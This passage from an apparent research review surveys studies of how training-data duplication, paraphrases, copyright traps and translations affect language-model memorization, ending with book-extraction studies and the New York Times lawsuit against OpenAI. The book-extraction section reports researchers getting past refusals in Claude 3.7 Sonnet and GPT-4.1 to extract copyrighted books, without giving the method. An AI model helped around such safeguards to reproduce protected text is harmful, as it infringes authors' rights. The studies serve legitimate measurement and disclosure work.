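Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive text early in training. Biderman and colleagues gave the same advice, but their reason was that developers could then check for memorization partway through training. The Hubble results suggest that such a check may overstate the final risk, because the model can still forget memorized text later in training.

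Other evidence on timing is mixed. Bordt and colleagues agree that models forget early copies, but found the strongest effect for questions repeated throughout training rather than near the end. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss family of models, describes a possible opposite effect, in which book passages from the first 9 trillion tokens seemed more strongly memorized than passages from the next 3 trillion. This evidence is weak because neither of the models tested showed any real memorization, even at 128 copies.

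Ordering is also limited in practice because a developer has to know which text is sensitive and find all of its copies. Any copy left later in the corpus can renew the model's memory of the text. A developer who could find every copy could often remove the text instead.

### The threshold depends on the test

How many copies a model needs to memorize a passage depends on what counts as memorization. The Hubble team measured the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens on the inserted Wikipedia passages, and ran an exact-match extraction test with 50-token prompts. Passages with four copies had a significantly lower loss than passages with none, but the model was no more likely to reproduce them exactly. Exact reproduction became more likely only at 16 copies. In a copyright dispute, one side could cite the loss as evidence that the model had memorized the passages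 with four copies, and the other could cite the extraction test as evidence that it had not.

Tests on the invented biographies show how much the result also depends on what an attacker already knows. Each biography follows a template that gives a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a random identification code. In the easiest version of the test, the model receives a biography with one detail missing and has to supply or choose that detail. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens did this with close to 100% accuracy when its training data contained 16 copies of a biography.

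Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. For example, the models could write out the identification code when given all the text before it, but produced a generic sentence when given only the name. The near-perfect score therefore applies to an attacker who already has most of the biography.

### Paraphrases instead of copies

In another pair of runs, Wei and colleagues replaced the copies of each biography with different paraphrases. A biography that would have had 64 identical copies now had 64 versions, each with the same facts. In the larger model, this made the facts easier to retrieve from a name alone, at least for biographies with many versions. One explanation is that varied wording teaches the model to connect each fact with the person rather than with the sentence before it.

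The benefit did not extend to every test. When the attacker knew everything except one detail, the larger model chose the right answer 89% of the time after training on paraphrases and 100% of the time after training on exact copies. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases couldn't generate the facts from a name at all. After training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both models did no better than guessing on the original questions.

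Removing identical copies of a biography may therefore not be enough to protect privacy if other pages state the same facts in different words. A model trained on those pages may be less likely to repeat any one of them verbatim but more likely to answer a question about the person.

### Position and training method

Two experiments with books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain works, show that the same number of copies can have very different effects. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. They inserted book excerpts between 1 and 128 times, with 500 excerpts at each count. Each excerpt filled the model's 8,192-token context window, the most text it can process at once.

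When prompted with the first 50 tokens of an excerpt that had fewer than eight copies, no model reproduced more than 50 tokens of it. At 128 copies, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of the 500 excerpts, while the 1-billion-parameter model did so for none.

Copying fell sharply when the prompt started even a short way into the excerpt. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the model relies on the first tokens in the window as a cue. The two smaller models also copied less when given longer prompts from the start of an excerpt, the opposite of what Carlini and colleagues found with GPT-Neo.

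The team then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with unrelated text and tested the models on the rest. They scored each output by how much of the true continuation it contained in the right order. For excerpts with 128 copies, the largest model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.18, which is about what unrelated texts get. The model had still learned from the copies, since its perplexity on the remaining text was 82 after one copy and 3.6 after 128. But at a perplexity of 3.6, the probability of an exact 50-token continuation is only about 10⁻²⁸.

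The Hubble team inserted its passages between other documents, so they could fall anywhere in the window. This is closer to how ordinary web pages appear in training, so the excerpts that always started at the beginning of the window are something of a worst case.

Fill-in-the-middle training also changes the effect of copies. Developers use it to teach models to complete gaps, especially in code. Each document is cut into three parts and the middle one is moved to the end, so the model predicts it after processing the text on both sides. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained one 3-billion-parameter model this way and another on text in its normal order, using the same book excerpts for both, with 1 to 128 copies.

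They tested about 337,000 stretches of 32 tokens and called a stretch extractable if the model would produce it at least once in 1,000 tries. The normal model had 3,279 extractable stretches and the fill-in-the-middle model 2,230. In the normal model, the extractable share rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, as it had for GPT-Neo. In the fill-in-the-middle model, it rose roughly linearly, and by 128 copies it was slightly higher than in the normal model.

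Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that this happens because the software cuts each copy in different places. The normal model trains on the same sequence every time, while the other model trains on many differently cut versions of it and takes longer to assign high probability to any long stretch. The log-linear curve therefore isn't a general law of how models respond to copies.

### Is there a safe number of copies?

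Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that privacy researchers focus too much on verbatim memorization and too little on risks such as leaked chat logs. They write that exact reproduction of pretraining data, especially text that appeared fewer than four times, doesn't pose significant privacy, security or copyright risks.

There is good evidence that models generally do not memorize long passages verbatim after seeing them once. Huang and colleagues inserted single copies of passages into the training of Pythia models. With 128 sequences per training step, memorization in the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, peaked at an average of only 12 tokens. Memorization was weaker with more sequences per step, and Pythia's original training used 1,024. Huang and colleagues call the memorization of a passage after one encounter an illusion.

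They also examined passages that the same model seemed to have memorized after very few encounters. Just over half came from templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. Most of the rest were slight variants of text elsewhere in the corpus or predictable patterns such as number sequences. Some of these passages had more copies than an exact count showed, and an earlier checkpoint could complete others before it had trained on them.

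The Hubble models also show little sign of having stored texts that were inserted only once. The larger model's membership inference score for book passages inserted once was 0.54. A model trained on none of the inserted texts scored 0.52 on the same test, so most of the difference from guessing may be chance.

For test questions, by contrast, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three standard tests of factual knowledge and common sense in the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens. Bordt and colleagues found that four copies raised the accuracy of a 774-million-parameter model by 15 points, and they estimate that one copy could add as much as 3. In their preliminary experiments, one copy often added only one or two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

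A test score can change after one copy because a multiple-choice question doesn't require the model to reproduce anything. The software compares the model's loss on each possible answer and picks the answer with the lowest. If the right answer has a loss of 2.00 and a wrong one 1.98, lowering the right answer's loss by 0.03 changes the result. The same reduction would make almost no difference to the chance of reproducing a paragraph.

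The gain also doesn't mean the model has learned the subject. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. When one sentence of a pair was in the training data, the Hubble models did worse on the other sentence than on pairs they had never trained on.

Many more copies are needed to raise scores when a test requires written answers. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into the training data of models with up to 344 million parameters. Scores hardly changed up to 10 copies, then rose sharply at around 100. The models had memorized the solutions without learning the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the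 largest model solved almost none of them, however many copies it had trained on.

Even so, a single copy reduced the loss on the solutions. For almost all the models, the loss fell below what Schaeffer and colleagues estimate unlimited training on the original corpus could achieve. They note that this may conflict with the view that memorization after one encounter is an illusion. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because one copy of MATH contains about 1.4 million tokens of solutions written in a similar style, and a model can learn the style without storing any particular solution. The researchers couldn't measure that effect on unseen problems from the test because they had inserted all of it. In Hubble, training on some of the biographies did make unseen ones in the same template easier to predict.

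For verbatim copying of ordinary passages, these results are mostly consistent with Mireshghallah and Li's claim, but they don't support a general limit of four copies. Huang and colleagues, one of the two sources cited for the claim, tested one copy and then 20 or 40 in their main experiments, so their results can't establish a threshold at four. A slightly inflated test score can mislead people who compare models, though it is not a privacy or copyright risk. Mireshghallah and Li themselves warn that fine-tuning on small collections carries a real risk of memorization, and that models can leak information by paraphrasing it or putting it in another language.

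Any limit would also have to account for corpus size. The MATH scores rose at about 100 copies in at most 7 billion tokens, or at least one copy per 70 million tokens. That is about 90 times the relative frequency of a text with 16 copies in Hubble's smaller corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, a limit of four copies in 100 billion tokens would become 600 copies in 15 trillion, the reported size of the training data for Llama 3. Hubble's two corpora differ in size by only a factor of five, far too narrow a range to justify such a limit.

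## Copyright traps and translations: copies that are not identical

Mapmakers have long put a few invented streets on their maps to catch competitors who copy them, and dictionary publishers have done the same with made-up entries. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to help authors detect whether a model was trained on their work. The author adds a unique invented sentence, called a copyright trap, to the work before publishing it, and later tests whether a model has memorized that sentence.

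A copyright trap has to occur many times before a test can detect it, but deduplication software deletes identical repeats. The search for traps that would survive deduplication led to the more general finding that models also memorize a passage by training on altered versions of it. A count of exact copies can therefore understate how often a model has effectively trained on a passage.

### How a trap works

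Meeus and colleagues put traps into 7,500 public-domain books. The books then went into the training data of CroissantLLM, an open French and English model with 1.3 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. The researchers generated most of the traps with another open model, Llama 2 7B. They inserted each trap into a single book between 1 and 1,000 times.

To test whether CroissantLLM had trained on a trap, the researchers divided its loss on the trap by Llama 2's loss on the same text. Dividing corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict, so a low ratio suggests that CroissantLLM trained on the trap. For comparison, they computed the same ratio for similar sentences that they had kept out of the training data.

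They summarised the results with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random trap has a lower ratio than a random unused sentence. Suppose two traps have ratios of 0.7 and 0.9, and two unused sentences have ratios of 0.8 and 1.0. The trap has the lower ratio in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. As with the earlier membership inference scores, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

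| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps with very many copies were reasonably easy to detect. Unusual wording also made detection easier. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to 0.8 for the least predictable.

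Even at an AUC of 0.748, a single trap is weak evidence, because an unused sentence would have the lower ratio about a quarter of the time. A publisher can get stronger evidence from many traps. If it compared each of 100 independent traps with an unused sentence, the trap would have the lower ratio in about 75 comparisons, five standard deviations above the 50 expected by chance.

Unlike a printed novel, a website can hide 1,000 copies of a copyright trap, such as an odd paragraph, in its code, where crawlers find them and readers don't. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that the crawling software Common Crawl uses finds this hidden text. Removing near-duplicate documents wouldn't remove these traps, but software that deletes repeated 50-token passages would reduce a 100-token trap to about one copy, which is close to undetectable.

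A detected trap also doesn't show where the developer got the text. If another site copied the page with the trap in it, the model could have trained on that copy instead.

### Ten versions of one trap

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) made each copy of a trap slightly different to get it past deduplication. They gave each of 100 books its own 100-token trap, inserting the original once along with nine variants, each with some tokens at random positions replaced by plausible alternatives. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM on the books and tested it for the original traps.

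Ten identical copies of a trap gave an AUC of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. One exact copy plus altered versions with four tokens replaced in each gave 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced, about a third of the trap, the AUC was 0.68, so even heavily altered versions raised it above the level for a single copy.

Four replacements at random positions often leave two versions with more than 50 consecutive tokens in common, which a suffix array would find. The researchers therefore also tried dividing the trap into equal sections and making one replacement in each. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of the longest stretch that any two versions of a trap shared.

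| Tokens replaced | AUC, random positions | Longest shared stretch | AUC, evenly spread | Longest shared stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.893 | 91 | 0.903 | 91 |
| 4 | 0.869 | 61 | 0.861 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.840 | 42 | 0.834 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.783 | 26 | 0.754 | 11 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 14 | 0.646 | 6 |

Four evenly spread replacements were usually enough to escape the 50-token threshold, and they hardly affected detection.

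This experiment compares altered copies with exact ones under the same conditions, but it doesn't show that ten altered traps would work on the open web. The 100 books contained only 8.7 million tokens, and ten exact copies were easier to detect there than 1,000 had been in CroissantLLM's original training. A developer who knew about traps could also search for them specifically.

### How much an altered copy counts

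In the final version of this work, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, the researchers measured the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one. They trained a model on n versions of a trap, one original and the rest altered, and worked out how many exact copies, m, would have given the same AUC. Each altered copy is then worth

(m − 1) / (n − 1)

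exact copies. Subtracting 1 removes the original from both counts. In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, the original and nine versions with ten tokens replaced had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Each altered version was therefore worth 5.36/9, or 0.60 of an exact copy.

A copy with one of its 100 tokens replaced was worth 0.90 of an exact copy, on average over five runs. The average fell to 0.78 with five tokens replaced, 0.65 with ten, 0.45 with 20 and 0.19 with 50. Three other models with 1 to 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

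The model could also connect fragments across interruptions. When the researchers cut a trap into 20-token pieces and inserted ten random tokens between them, the copy was still worth 0.70. When they scattered the same pieces through the training data, so that the model never processed them together, the figure fell to 0.48. They use the term "mosaic memory" for this ability to assemble a passage from overlapping fragments. Reordering did more damage than inserting tokens, as reversing the relative order of just 10% of the token pairs reduced the value of a copy to about 0.53.

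These figures come from membership inference, which averages the loss over a whole passage. Altered copies seem to help less with reproducing the text. The researchers prompted GPT-Neo 2.7B with the first half of each trap and compared its output with the true second half. The average similarity was 11% after one copy, 34% after ten exact copies, and 20% when nine of the ten copies had ten tokens replaced. The altered copies therefore gave less than half of the improvement that exact copies did.

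Templates show why the two measures can differ. If 100 pages share a paragraph in which only the town's name changes, a model can learn to predict nearly every word and still get the town wrong in any particular version.

### Shared wording and shared meaning

An altered copy keeps most of the original's wording and often its meaning, so the team tried to separate their effects. Preserving the meaning helped a little. A copy was worth 0.65 with ten tokens replaced by plausible alternatives, and 0.54 with ten random replacements, which often produced nonsense.

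Paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change much of the wording, increased memorization far less than light edits did. Those by Llama 3 8B counted as 0.13 of an exact copy, those by Mistral 7B as 0.21 and those by GPT-4o as 0.34. GPT-4o's paraphrases also shared the most wording with the originals, with an average of 29 four-token runs in common, compared with 8 for Llama 3's. Twenty random replacements, which distorted the meaning, had the same effect as GPT-4o's paraphrases. Shared wording is therefore more likely than shared meaning to have caused most of the memorization, at least in GPT-Neo 1.3B, the only model in the paraphrase test. The researchers note that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

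Imperial College London, where the team works, announced the results in an article by Ntumba (2026), *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*. Ntumba writes that modified or reworded text contributes nearly as much to memorization as exact copies do, which is true of light edits but not of the paraphrases. Ntumba also gives the example of colleagues who ask a chatbot for help with different documents about the same confidential project, a case the experiments didn't include. Prompts that share facts but little wording would probably add much less to verbatim memorization than the altered traps did.

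### Altered copies in real corpora

Shilov and colleagues also looked for fuzzy duplicates in the Pile. They sampled 2,000 passages of 100 tokens, each with between 32 and 1,024 exact copies, and searched for versions with up to four tokens replaced. Almost 30% of the passages had at least one such version, and 10% had more altered versions than exact copies. Both figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only versions that occurred at least twice and left out the copyrighted parts of the Pile.

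The earlier work on GPT-Neo grouped passages from the Pile by their number of exact copies, so some of the memorization that seemed to come from those copies may have come from altered ones.

Even deduplicated corpora contain fuzzy duplicates. Removing near-duplicate documents cut the source data for SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens, almost in half, but more than 700,000 passages still had at least 1,000 exact copies each. For 100 passages with about 1,000 copies each, the mosaic memory paper searched 5% of the corpus and estimated an average of about 4,000 altered versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some of these versions came from templates, such as the one behind Wikipedia's articles on French communes.

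Deleting every version that shared 50 consecutive tokens with the original would have removed many of the closest versions, but about 2,500 versions of each passage within 20 edits of the original would have remained. This lends some support to Carlini and colleagues' untested explanation for why some passages in C4 stayed easy to extract after deduplication.

### Completing a passage after its removal

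Developers usually decide whether a corpus contains a text by looking for shared runs of tokens, called n-grams. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues examined, a text is in the training data if it shares at least one run of n tokens with it. In their deletion test, where new models still completed up to 40% of the removed passages, n was 50. The share was similar for models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (Their test was easier than the usual one, because the models received 25 tokens and had to produce only the next 25.)

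A smaller n catches more altered copies but also matches ordinary phrases. With n set to five, almost any English paragraph would count as part of a large corpus, even if no one has published it. Therefore, no single value of n separates texts a model has effectively trained on from texts it hasn't.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this problem. They briefly fine-tuned models on many corrupted versions of a recent text, none of which contained a long run of the original. Some of the models could then write out the original word for word, and larger models were generally better at it. A dishonest developer could train on a test this way and truthfully report that no n-grams matched.

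### When a translation acts like a copy

An English article and its French translation share almost no tokens, so none of these searches would match them. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still learn the same thing from both. They computed the direction in which training on each of 1,000 English web documents, and on its French, German and Chinese translations, would change a model's parameters. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

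In weaker models, the updates for a text and its translation were often no more similar than those for two unrelated English documents. A text's language affected the update more than its content did. In stronger models, a text and its translation consistently produced more similar updates than unrelated documents did, and the similarity grew during training.

Very large corpora also contain more documents with close counterparts. Kazdan and colleagues measured this with an embedding model, which converts each document into a list of numbers so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. They applied it to about 190 million educational web pages from a corpus without exact or near copies, then measured the distance from each page to its nearest neighbour in samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages. The average distance shrank along a steady curve as the samples grew to 10 million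 pages, and much faster than that curve in larger samples. In a corpus of AI-generated text, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that sample size.

To estimate what this overlap costs, Kazdan and colleagues treat each document as one way of expressing an underlying meaning. Suppose a model trains on n documents that express K equally common meanings. On average, each document then shares its meaning with (n − 1)/K others. Let ρ be the similarity between the updates from two documents with the same meaning, after subtracting what all updates have in common, and assume that documents with different meanings produce unrelated updates. If one document's update has variance σ², the average of all n updates has variance

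(σ²/n) × (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

For n independent documents, the variance would be just σ²/n. The n overlapping documents are therefore equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

If 10 million documents express 1 million meanings and ρ is 0.1, the denominator is about 2 and the effective sample size is about 5 million. If ρ is 0.5 instead, the denominator is about 6 and the effective size is about 1.7 million. Adding more wordings of the same meanings can't raise the effective size above K/ρ, which is 2 million when ρ is 0.5. Since ρ is higher in stronger models, the same corpus has a smaller effective size for them.

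The evidence that this overlap harms training is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Kazdan and colleagues could not afford controlled training runs at the scale where models recognise translations, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in, which they describe as a worst case. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from limited pools. The smaller models did about as well as they did with practically unlimited text, while the larger ones did increasingly worse by comparison. Translations should do less damage than exact repeats, because the training updates they produce are only partly alike and the model also learns another language from them.

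These results can be reconciled with the small effect of paraphrases on GPT-Neo because the two teams measured different things. Training on two similar texts can strengthen what they have in common, such as their facts, without making the exact words of either much more likely. For example, the larger of the Hubble models trained on paraphrased biographies became better at supplying facts about a person from the name alone.

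### Reworded test questions

A model can answer a test question correctly without reproducing its wording, so versions of the question with the same meaning may matter more for test scores than for verbatim copying. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, searched for such versions in the training data of Olmo 3. They embedded 1% of its pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data, then had an AI model judge the closest matches to each question. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one equivalent among its 100 closest matches, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

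These matches don't mean that anyone leaked the tests. One MBPP problem, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and many programmers have written that function independently.

The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on half of the questions from three tests, either in their original form or reworded. MuSR tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. Where the researchers tried several kinds of rewording, the table gives the range.

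| Test | Training questions | Accuracy on the half used for training | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% |
| MuSR | Original | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | Reworded | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% |
| MBPP | Original | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | Reworded | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Original | 48.4% | 43.4% |
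| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |

For MuSR, training on reworded questions helped as much as training on the originals, and the model improved equally on questions it had not trained on in any form. It had therefore learned how to handle that type of question rather than storing particular answers. The skill was narrow, because the model's score on another test about mysteries hardly changed. A stronger model wrote the worked answers in the training examples, which may explain some of the gain, and answers from a better model produced larger gains.

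ZebraLogic is an important exception. Rewording its puzzles removed most or all of the benefit, and one combination of changes made the model worse.

In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with reworded questions from the MuSR test. Compared with training on the ordinary examples alone, this raised Olmo 3's accuracy by 16.9 percentage points on the questions that had been reworded and by 11.4 points on the rest of the test. Two Qwen models improved by similar amounts. Training on exact copies of the questions improved accuracy on the rest of the test for the Qwen models but not for Olmo 3.

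That experiment used about four reworded versions of each question per 10,000 examples, a rate based on the team's estimate for MBPP. MBPP problems are simple tasks that many people write about, but the team found no equivalents of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data. Harder CodeForces problems were also less likely to have equivalents. The experiment may therefore overstate how much accidental overlap raises scores on difficult tests.

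### What counts of identical strings miss

Semantic deduplication tries to remove texts with the same meaning. The software embeds every document and keeps only one from any group whose embeddings are closer together than a chosen threshold. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* reports that, in earlier work, this made training up to 15% more efficient for smaller models. The paper suggests that stricter matching of wording might work even better, since wording causes most of the memorization, but it does not test this.

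The threshold is difficult to choose because even very close matches are often not equivalent. Among the closest 0.1% of matches to MBPP problems, Spiesberger and colleagues judged only 40% to be equivalent. A threshold loose enough to catch translations could also delete different articles on the same subject. Deleting the translations would also remove text that a multilingual model needs.

Another option is to keep the altered copies and include them in the count. A typical SlimPajama passage with 1,000 exact copies has about 4,000 more versions within 14 edits. If each of those is worth 0.6 of an exact copy, the low end of the team's estimate for that range, the passage effectively has 3,400 copies. This figure is rough because the team measured the value of altered copies with ten versions of each trap in a small collection of books.

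The weights would also have to depend on what the count is meant to predict. A French translation adds almost nothing to the chance that a model will recite the English original, but it may help the model answer questions about its contents. Training on a reworded test question can raise a model's score even on questions that appear nowhere in its training data. Those questions have a duplicate count of zero, so the count would not predict the higher score.

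## Harry Potter and the New York Times: copying of protected works

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than 100 pending lawsuits accuse the makers of generative AI of infringing copyright. Copyright disputes concern particular works, such as one novel or one newspaper article, while most research on memorization reports averages over thousands of passages. Some of the works that models can reproduce at length are among the world's most famous. People pirate, quote and republish popular works, so the number of copies could explain why a model can recite the first *Harry Potter* book but not a less famous novel. OpenAI has given much the same explanation for newspaper articles that ChatGPT reproduced.

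### Two hundred books and 14 models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with downloadable parameters. The test used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They chose 100 at random and the rest by hand. The hand-picked books included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta, the maker of the Llama models.

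The method, probabilistic extraction, calculated how likely a model was to produce the next 50 tokens of a book when prompted with the previous 50. The software repeated this calculation every ten characters through each book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping stretches for *The Great Gatsby* (270,870 characters). A stretch counted as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries.

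The researchers then calculated how much of each book they could extract at a chosen probability threshold, τ:

coverage(τ) = characters inside at least one 50-token suffix with probability τ or higher / all characters in the book

With τ at 50%, someone who entered the preceding 50 tokens would get the exact continuation at least half the time, on average. The table compares the first *Harry Potter* book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

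| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

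All three models were trained on Books3. Llama 3.1 70B also memorized all of George Orwell's *1984*. Even at the 0.1% threshold, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, although it exceeded 10% for many.

The prompts used to measure coverage come from the book, so high coverage doesn't show that a model can write out the book unaided. To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the entire book.

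The same model had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. A model that had memorized 1,000 of the collection's books in full, and nothing from the others, would score about 0.5%. A company can therefore cite a very low average even if its model contains some authors' whole books.

Chance can't explain these results. The researchers ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training cutoff. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only extractable text was the copyright notice and some popular quotations. No other passage had a probability above 10⁻¹³% of being reproduced.

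### Why some books and not others

Cooper and colleagues suspected in advance that models would memorize popular books more, partly because other sources repeat the text of these books. They write that it is still not fully clear why models memorize some training data. Possible causes include complete copies of a book, quotations on the web, the size of the model and repeated passes through the training data.

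Model size probably explains part of the gap between Pythia 12B and the much larger Llama models. But Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B are almost the same size, and coverage of *Harry Potter* at the 1% threshold rose from 25% in the older model to 91% in the newer one. Llama 3.1 also trained on a much larger corpus, so a fixed number of copies would have been a smaller share of its training data. Llama 3.1 may have trained on more copies of the book, made more passes over them, or memorized more from each one.

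Repeated passes alone can't explain the gap between books. If Meta had trained on Books3 five times, *Sandman Slim* would have come up five times too. But extra passes would widen any existing difference. Over five passes, a book with one copy in the corpus would come up five times, and a book with 20 copies 100 times.

Quotations tend to leave only patches of memorized text. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books. When the researchers tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book in Books3, they could extract text from only four small areas. These contained widely repeated quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

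People quote *Harry Potter* on the web much more than most books, but they quote favourite lines far more often than routine narration. Covering an 80,000-word novel once would take 800 quotations of 100 words each, placed end to end. The larger Hubble model, which trained on far less text than Llama 3.1, began to reproduce inserted passages exactly when its training data contained 16 copies of them. Covering the whole novel 16 times would take 12,800 quotations.

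The file of *1984* in Books3 also includes an editor's foreword and appendix, which Llama 3.1 70B did not memorize, and selections from Orwell's other writing, which it memorized to a high degree. The model trained on all of this text whenever it trained on the whole file, so neither the model's size nor the number of passes over the file can explain the difference. Orwell's writing is available in many other editions and on many websites, while the foreword probably isn't. This suggests that the model memorized *1984* from several complete or nearly complete copies. However, this is only one file, and the researchers did not count the copies.

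The Hubble experiments test the effect of fame more directly. The team inserted passages from popular and unpopular public-domain books into the training data the same number of times and found little difference in how well the models memorized them. The team had first removed web pages that already contained the passages, so the popular books had few extra copies in the data, though other pages could still discuss them. Fame therefore seems to matter mainly because famous books are copied more often. However, the Hubble models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B might learn more from summaries and discussion.

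A few extra copies probably wouldn't explain the memorization of *Harry Potter*. In the earlier experiments with excerpts from Project Gutenberg, fewer than eight copies never led to long verbatim copying, and those models trained on less than a hundredth as much text as Llama 3.1. Most likely, Llama 3.1 trained on many full-length copies, and its size and any repeated passes over the data increased their effect. Outsiders can't confirm this because Meta has not released the training data.

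### Books from four commercial models

Anyone can run Llama without filters, but companies train their commercial chatbots to refuse requests for protected text and often screen the output. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether four commercial models would still reproduce books. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and told the companies about the results before publishing them in January 2026.

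The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. They measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long blocks of nearly exact text. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the highest shares were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied directly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter.

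Extraction was also fairly cheap. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, puts the cost of the *Harry Potter* runs at $2.44 for Gemini and $8.16 for Grok. Runs on Claude cost between $55 and $135 per book.

Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of them still under copyright. But most of the experiments on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the models, because they chose different settings for each one and report individual runs. A low score can also result from a refusal, so the 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is weak evidence of how much of the book the model has stored.

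The study offers some evidence that many models memorize widely copied books. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, and models from three other companies reproduced most of *Harry Potter*. A cause common to all four companies, such as many copies on the web or in pirated collections, would explain this better than a peculiarity of Meta's training. But the researchers did not test a random sample of books on the commercial models, so the results don't show how closely the models agree on less famous ones.

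### The New York Times and OpenAI's explanation

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. An exhibit to its complaint gave 100 examples of GPT-4 output that closely copied Times articles. The complaint discussed articles including a 2019 investigation of predatory lending in New York's taxi industry and a 2012 review of a restaurant owned by the television chef Guy Fieri.

OpenAI replied in January 2024 with a blog post called *OpenAI and journalism*. The company described regurgitation as "a rare bug" and blamed duplicates for the cases in question, saying that the articles were years old and had spread across many third-party websites.

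OpenAI repeated the general argument in September 2026, when it asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial in the case brought by book authors. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes duplication as one of the most significant causes of memorization. According to the brief, a model may be trained on an often-repeated passage from a book or article hundreds of times and treat it as a common pattern, as it would an idiom or the Gettysburg Address.

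This account of the Times examples is plausible because news has far more near-duplicates than general web text, and a much-republished investigation is the kind of article a model would be likely to memorize. But OpenAI says it has removed duplicates since at least 2019, when it was working on GPT-2. It added a search for near-copies with GPT-3. For later models, it also looked for repeated phrases, such as long passages that many book reviews quote.

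If duplicates caused the copying, some must have survived those steps. That would not be surprising, since many copies of news stories are altered. But the two statements mean that OpenAI can't cite its deduplication as proof that few copies remained.

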